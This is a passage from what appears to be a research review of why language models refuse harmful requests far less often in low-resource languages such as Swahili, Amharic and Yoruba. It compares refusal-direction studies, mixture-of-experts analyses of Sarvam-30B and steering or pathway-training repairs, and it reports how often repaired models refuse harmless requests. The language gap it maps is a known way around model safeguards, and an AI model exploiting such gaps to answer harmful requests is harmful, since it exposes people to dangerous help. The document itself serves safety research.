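These two results can both be true. In the earlier example, the English direction was (4, 3). Suppose that in Swahili harmful requests average (2.4, 1.3) and harmless ones average (2, 1). The difference is (0.4, 0.3), so the retained component is 2.5 / 25, or 10%. The average score is 2.7 for harmful requests and 2.2 for harmless ones. If each request scores within 0.2 of its group's average, every harmful request scores above every harmless one, and the AUC is 1. But if the model refuses only when the score exceeds 5, it will refuse none of the harmful requests.

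Aziz and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. Harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The three models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones.

The negative values are harder to reconcile. A negative retained component means that harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones, which should normally push the AUC below 0.5. Both studies tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in Amharic and Swahili, and their results conflict. Oppong and colleagues report negative values for three of the four model-language pairings, while Aziz and colleagues found good separation in all four.

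One possible reason is that the directions were computed from different languages. Oppong and colleagues used only English, while Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages: English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. Pooling should average out features specific to English, so their direction may work better in other languages. Only their results for the other 13 languages, including Amharic and Swahili, test transfer, because those languages were not used to compute the direction.

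The choice of harmless requests is probably a bigger problem. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmless requests into every language. Oppong and colleagues took theirs from a prompt-safety dataset for English, a collection of parallel sentences for Twi, and instruction datasets for the other three languages. In their data, harmful and harmless text therefore also differ in topic and format, in ways that vary by language. These differences could hide a shared signal of harm or even reverse its sign.

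Oppong and colleagues also compared the literal translations with versions that native speakers had rewritten to suit local culture. The directions for the two versions had cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, which they interpret as evidence that the model represents the two versions alike. But they subtracted the same harmless text from both, so the directions would also be similar if they mainly reflected the difference between two datasets.

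The choice of layer matters less, at least for Qwen. Oppong and colleagues used layer 16 in every model, and Aziz and colleagues used layer 15 in Qwen and layer 10 in Llama.

Repeating the retained-component test with translated harmless requests would show how much of the conflict comes from the data. Some of the weakness would probably remain, because Ivanova used translated harmless requests and still found the Bashkir direction almost unrelated to the English one.

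### Readable harm and poor comprehension

Aziz and colleagues have the better evidence that signs of harm are present, but their title claims more than they show. They took harmful requests from safety tests and harmless ones from everyday instructions, so the two sets differ in subject as well as in harm. A model could separate a request about hacking from one about cooking without representing either as harmful. However, the direction did influence refusals, so the difference in subject is less likely to be the whole explanation.

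The models may also have been poor at these languages. On a four-option exam in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, the three models scored between 23% and 35%, and guessing would score 25%. The judge that labelled refusals counted a garbled or irrelevant answer as a failure to refuse, so some "action failures" may be failures to write a usable answer.

The automated judges introduce large errors. Aziz and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested Gemma 2 9B on 572 harmful PolyRefuse requests in Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the original answers, and their results give a refusal rate of 67%. Wang and colleagues translated the answers into English before an automated classifier judged them, and their results imply a rate of 43%.

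### Harm and refusal in Sarvam-30B

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) used a stricter comparison that paired each harmful request with a similar harmless one. They studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and Indian languages, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

In the middle of the network, the difference between harmful and harmless requests pointed in almost the same direction in every language. The cosine similarity was about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. The difference was longer in English (37.4, compared with 22 to 25), so harmfulness changed the activations more in English. These figures imply a retained component of roughly 53% to 60%, far higher than almost all the values Oppong and colleagues found. The paired requests may explain part of that gap, but a model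 built for Hindi should also handle Hindi better than general models handle Twi.

Kompella and Mahajan then computed the difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it complied. This difference was nearly unrelated to the one between harmful and harmless requests. The model therefore seems to detect harm in its middle layers and produce the refusal through a different change in layers near the end.

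The later change depends more on language. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. At layer 11, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. By the last layer, at most two were. Kompella and Mahajan present this only as a candidate explanation for how a model can register harm equally in two languages but refuse in only one.

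They partly repeated the analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English. The overlap between experts followed the same pattern. However, they ran this model without reasoning, so they could not use it to check how Sarvam's refusals develop during reasoning.

### Repairs and refused harmless requests

If models detect harm but don't refuse, using that signal better should restore some refusals. Aziz and colleagues tried this without changing the models' weights. They trained a small classifier on activations from the ten high-resource languages and adjusted it using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. When the classifier judged a request harmful, they strengthened the refusal direction. Otherwise, they weakened it to avoid needless refusals.

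The table gives averages over the six low-resource languages.

| Model | Harmful refused, before | Harmful refused, after | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 62.7% | 13.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3% | 90.8% | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% | 48.0% | 5.9% | 6.5% |

In every model, the new method increased refusals of harmful requests more than refusals of harmless ones. With AdaSteer, an existing method given the same data, the models refused 53% of harmless requests on average. The new method still did badly in some languages, such as Yoruba, where Qwen refused almost half of harmless requests. Without the target-language examples, the repair narrowed the gap between Llama's refusals of harmful and harmless requests.

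The researchers also report that the models' general ability was unchanged, based on the four-option exam, but most scores were already so close to chance that they had little room to fall.

The remaining failures show the limits of the "action failure" explanation. In Amharic, the classifier correctly flagged 84% of the harmful requests to Qwen, but more than 60% of those requests still got no refusal, even with the direction strengthened. In Gemma, by contrast, almost all the remaining failures were requests that the classifier had missed.

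Kompella and Mahajan tested two ways to make Sarvam-30B refuse harmful requests it had answered. Strengthening the harm signal at every step of generation produced refusals for 65% of them and for 4% of harmless requests. A random change of the same size produced refusals for about 13% of the harmful requests. Damping a late component that opposed refusal produced refusals for 54%, affected one of 35 harmless requests and made the model's text predictions slightly worse. These tests were small, and the 95% interval around the 65% figure runs from 50% to 78%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the best attempt to amplify refusals raised the refusal rate by 24 points, to 59%, and stronger amplification broke the model's output.

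*Who Bridges Safety?* identifies safety pathways, which are connections between neurons in neighbouring layers that are active when a model refuses a harmful request. English and other languages shared some of these pathways. Models tended to be safer in languages that shared more of them with English. Changing the weights to disrupt the shared pathways weakened refusals far more than disrupting random ones did.

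The researchers then trained only the English pathways' parameters, less than 1% of each model, on harmful requests and safe answers in English and other languages. Across English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili, Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe-response rate on MultiJail fell from 34.9% to 4.6%. Training a random set of pathways of the same size also helped, but less. Over a wider set of languages, it lowered Llama's rate from 31.9% to 9.0%, while training the English pathways lowered it to 5.0%.

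Those models were trained on safety examples in most of the languages tested, so the gains are not evidence of transfer. A smaller experiment left one language at a time out of the safety training. In Gemma 2 9B, the average rate in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Some safety behaviour therefore transferred to languages without safety examples, though Bengali improved only from 13.0% to 7.3%.

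The results for Qwen3-8B are less clear. Its rate after training was 8.3%, but the study gives two rates for the original model, 15.2% and 28.1%, apparently over different sets of languages. Training on English alone left the rate at 23.4%, so if the original rate was 15.2%, that training made the model less safe.

Qwen3-8B's refusal rate also rose from 1.6% to 5.6% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, while the rates for Gemma and Llama fell slightly. XSTest is in English, so it is a poor measure of whether the repaired models refuse too much in Bengali or Swahili.

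### How this compares with facts

Studies of facts and of refusals both find that models can fail to use information they have. Models store many facts they can't recall, and some wrong answers may come from attention heads that retrieve the wrong information. Similarly, the activations for a harmful request in Khmer can contain signs that the request is harmful even when the model answers it.

Refusal should be easier to repair across languages than factual recall. Strengthening one direction in a model's activations can help it refuse both phishing and bomb-making requests, but no comparable adjustment would let it recall in Japanese every fact it learned only in German.

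Parallel directions don't show that knowledge about harm transferred from one language to another, since a model could have learned it separately in each language, as it can with facts.

Researchers could test this by inventing a poison and describing its effects only in English training text. They would then give the model a Swahili request involving the poison that would sound harmless to anyone who didn't know its effects. If the model's score along the refusal direction rose, the model would be applying what it learned in English to the Swahili request. The experiments with invented facts suggest that the score would barely rise, even in a model that reliably refuses familiar harmful requests in Swahili.
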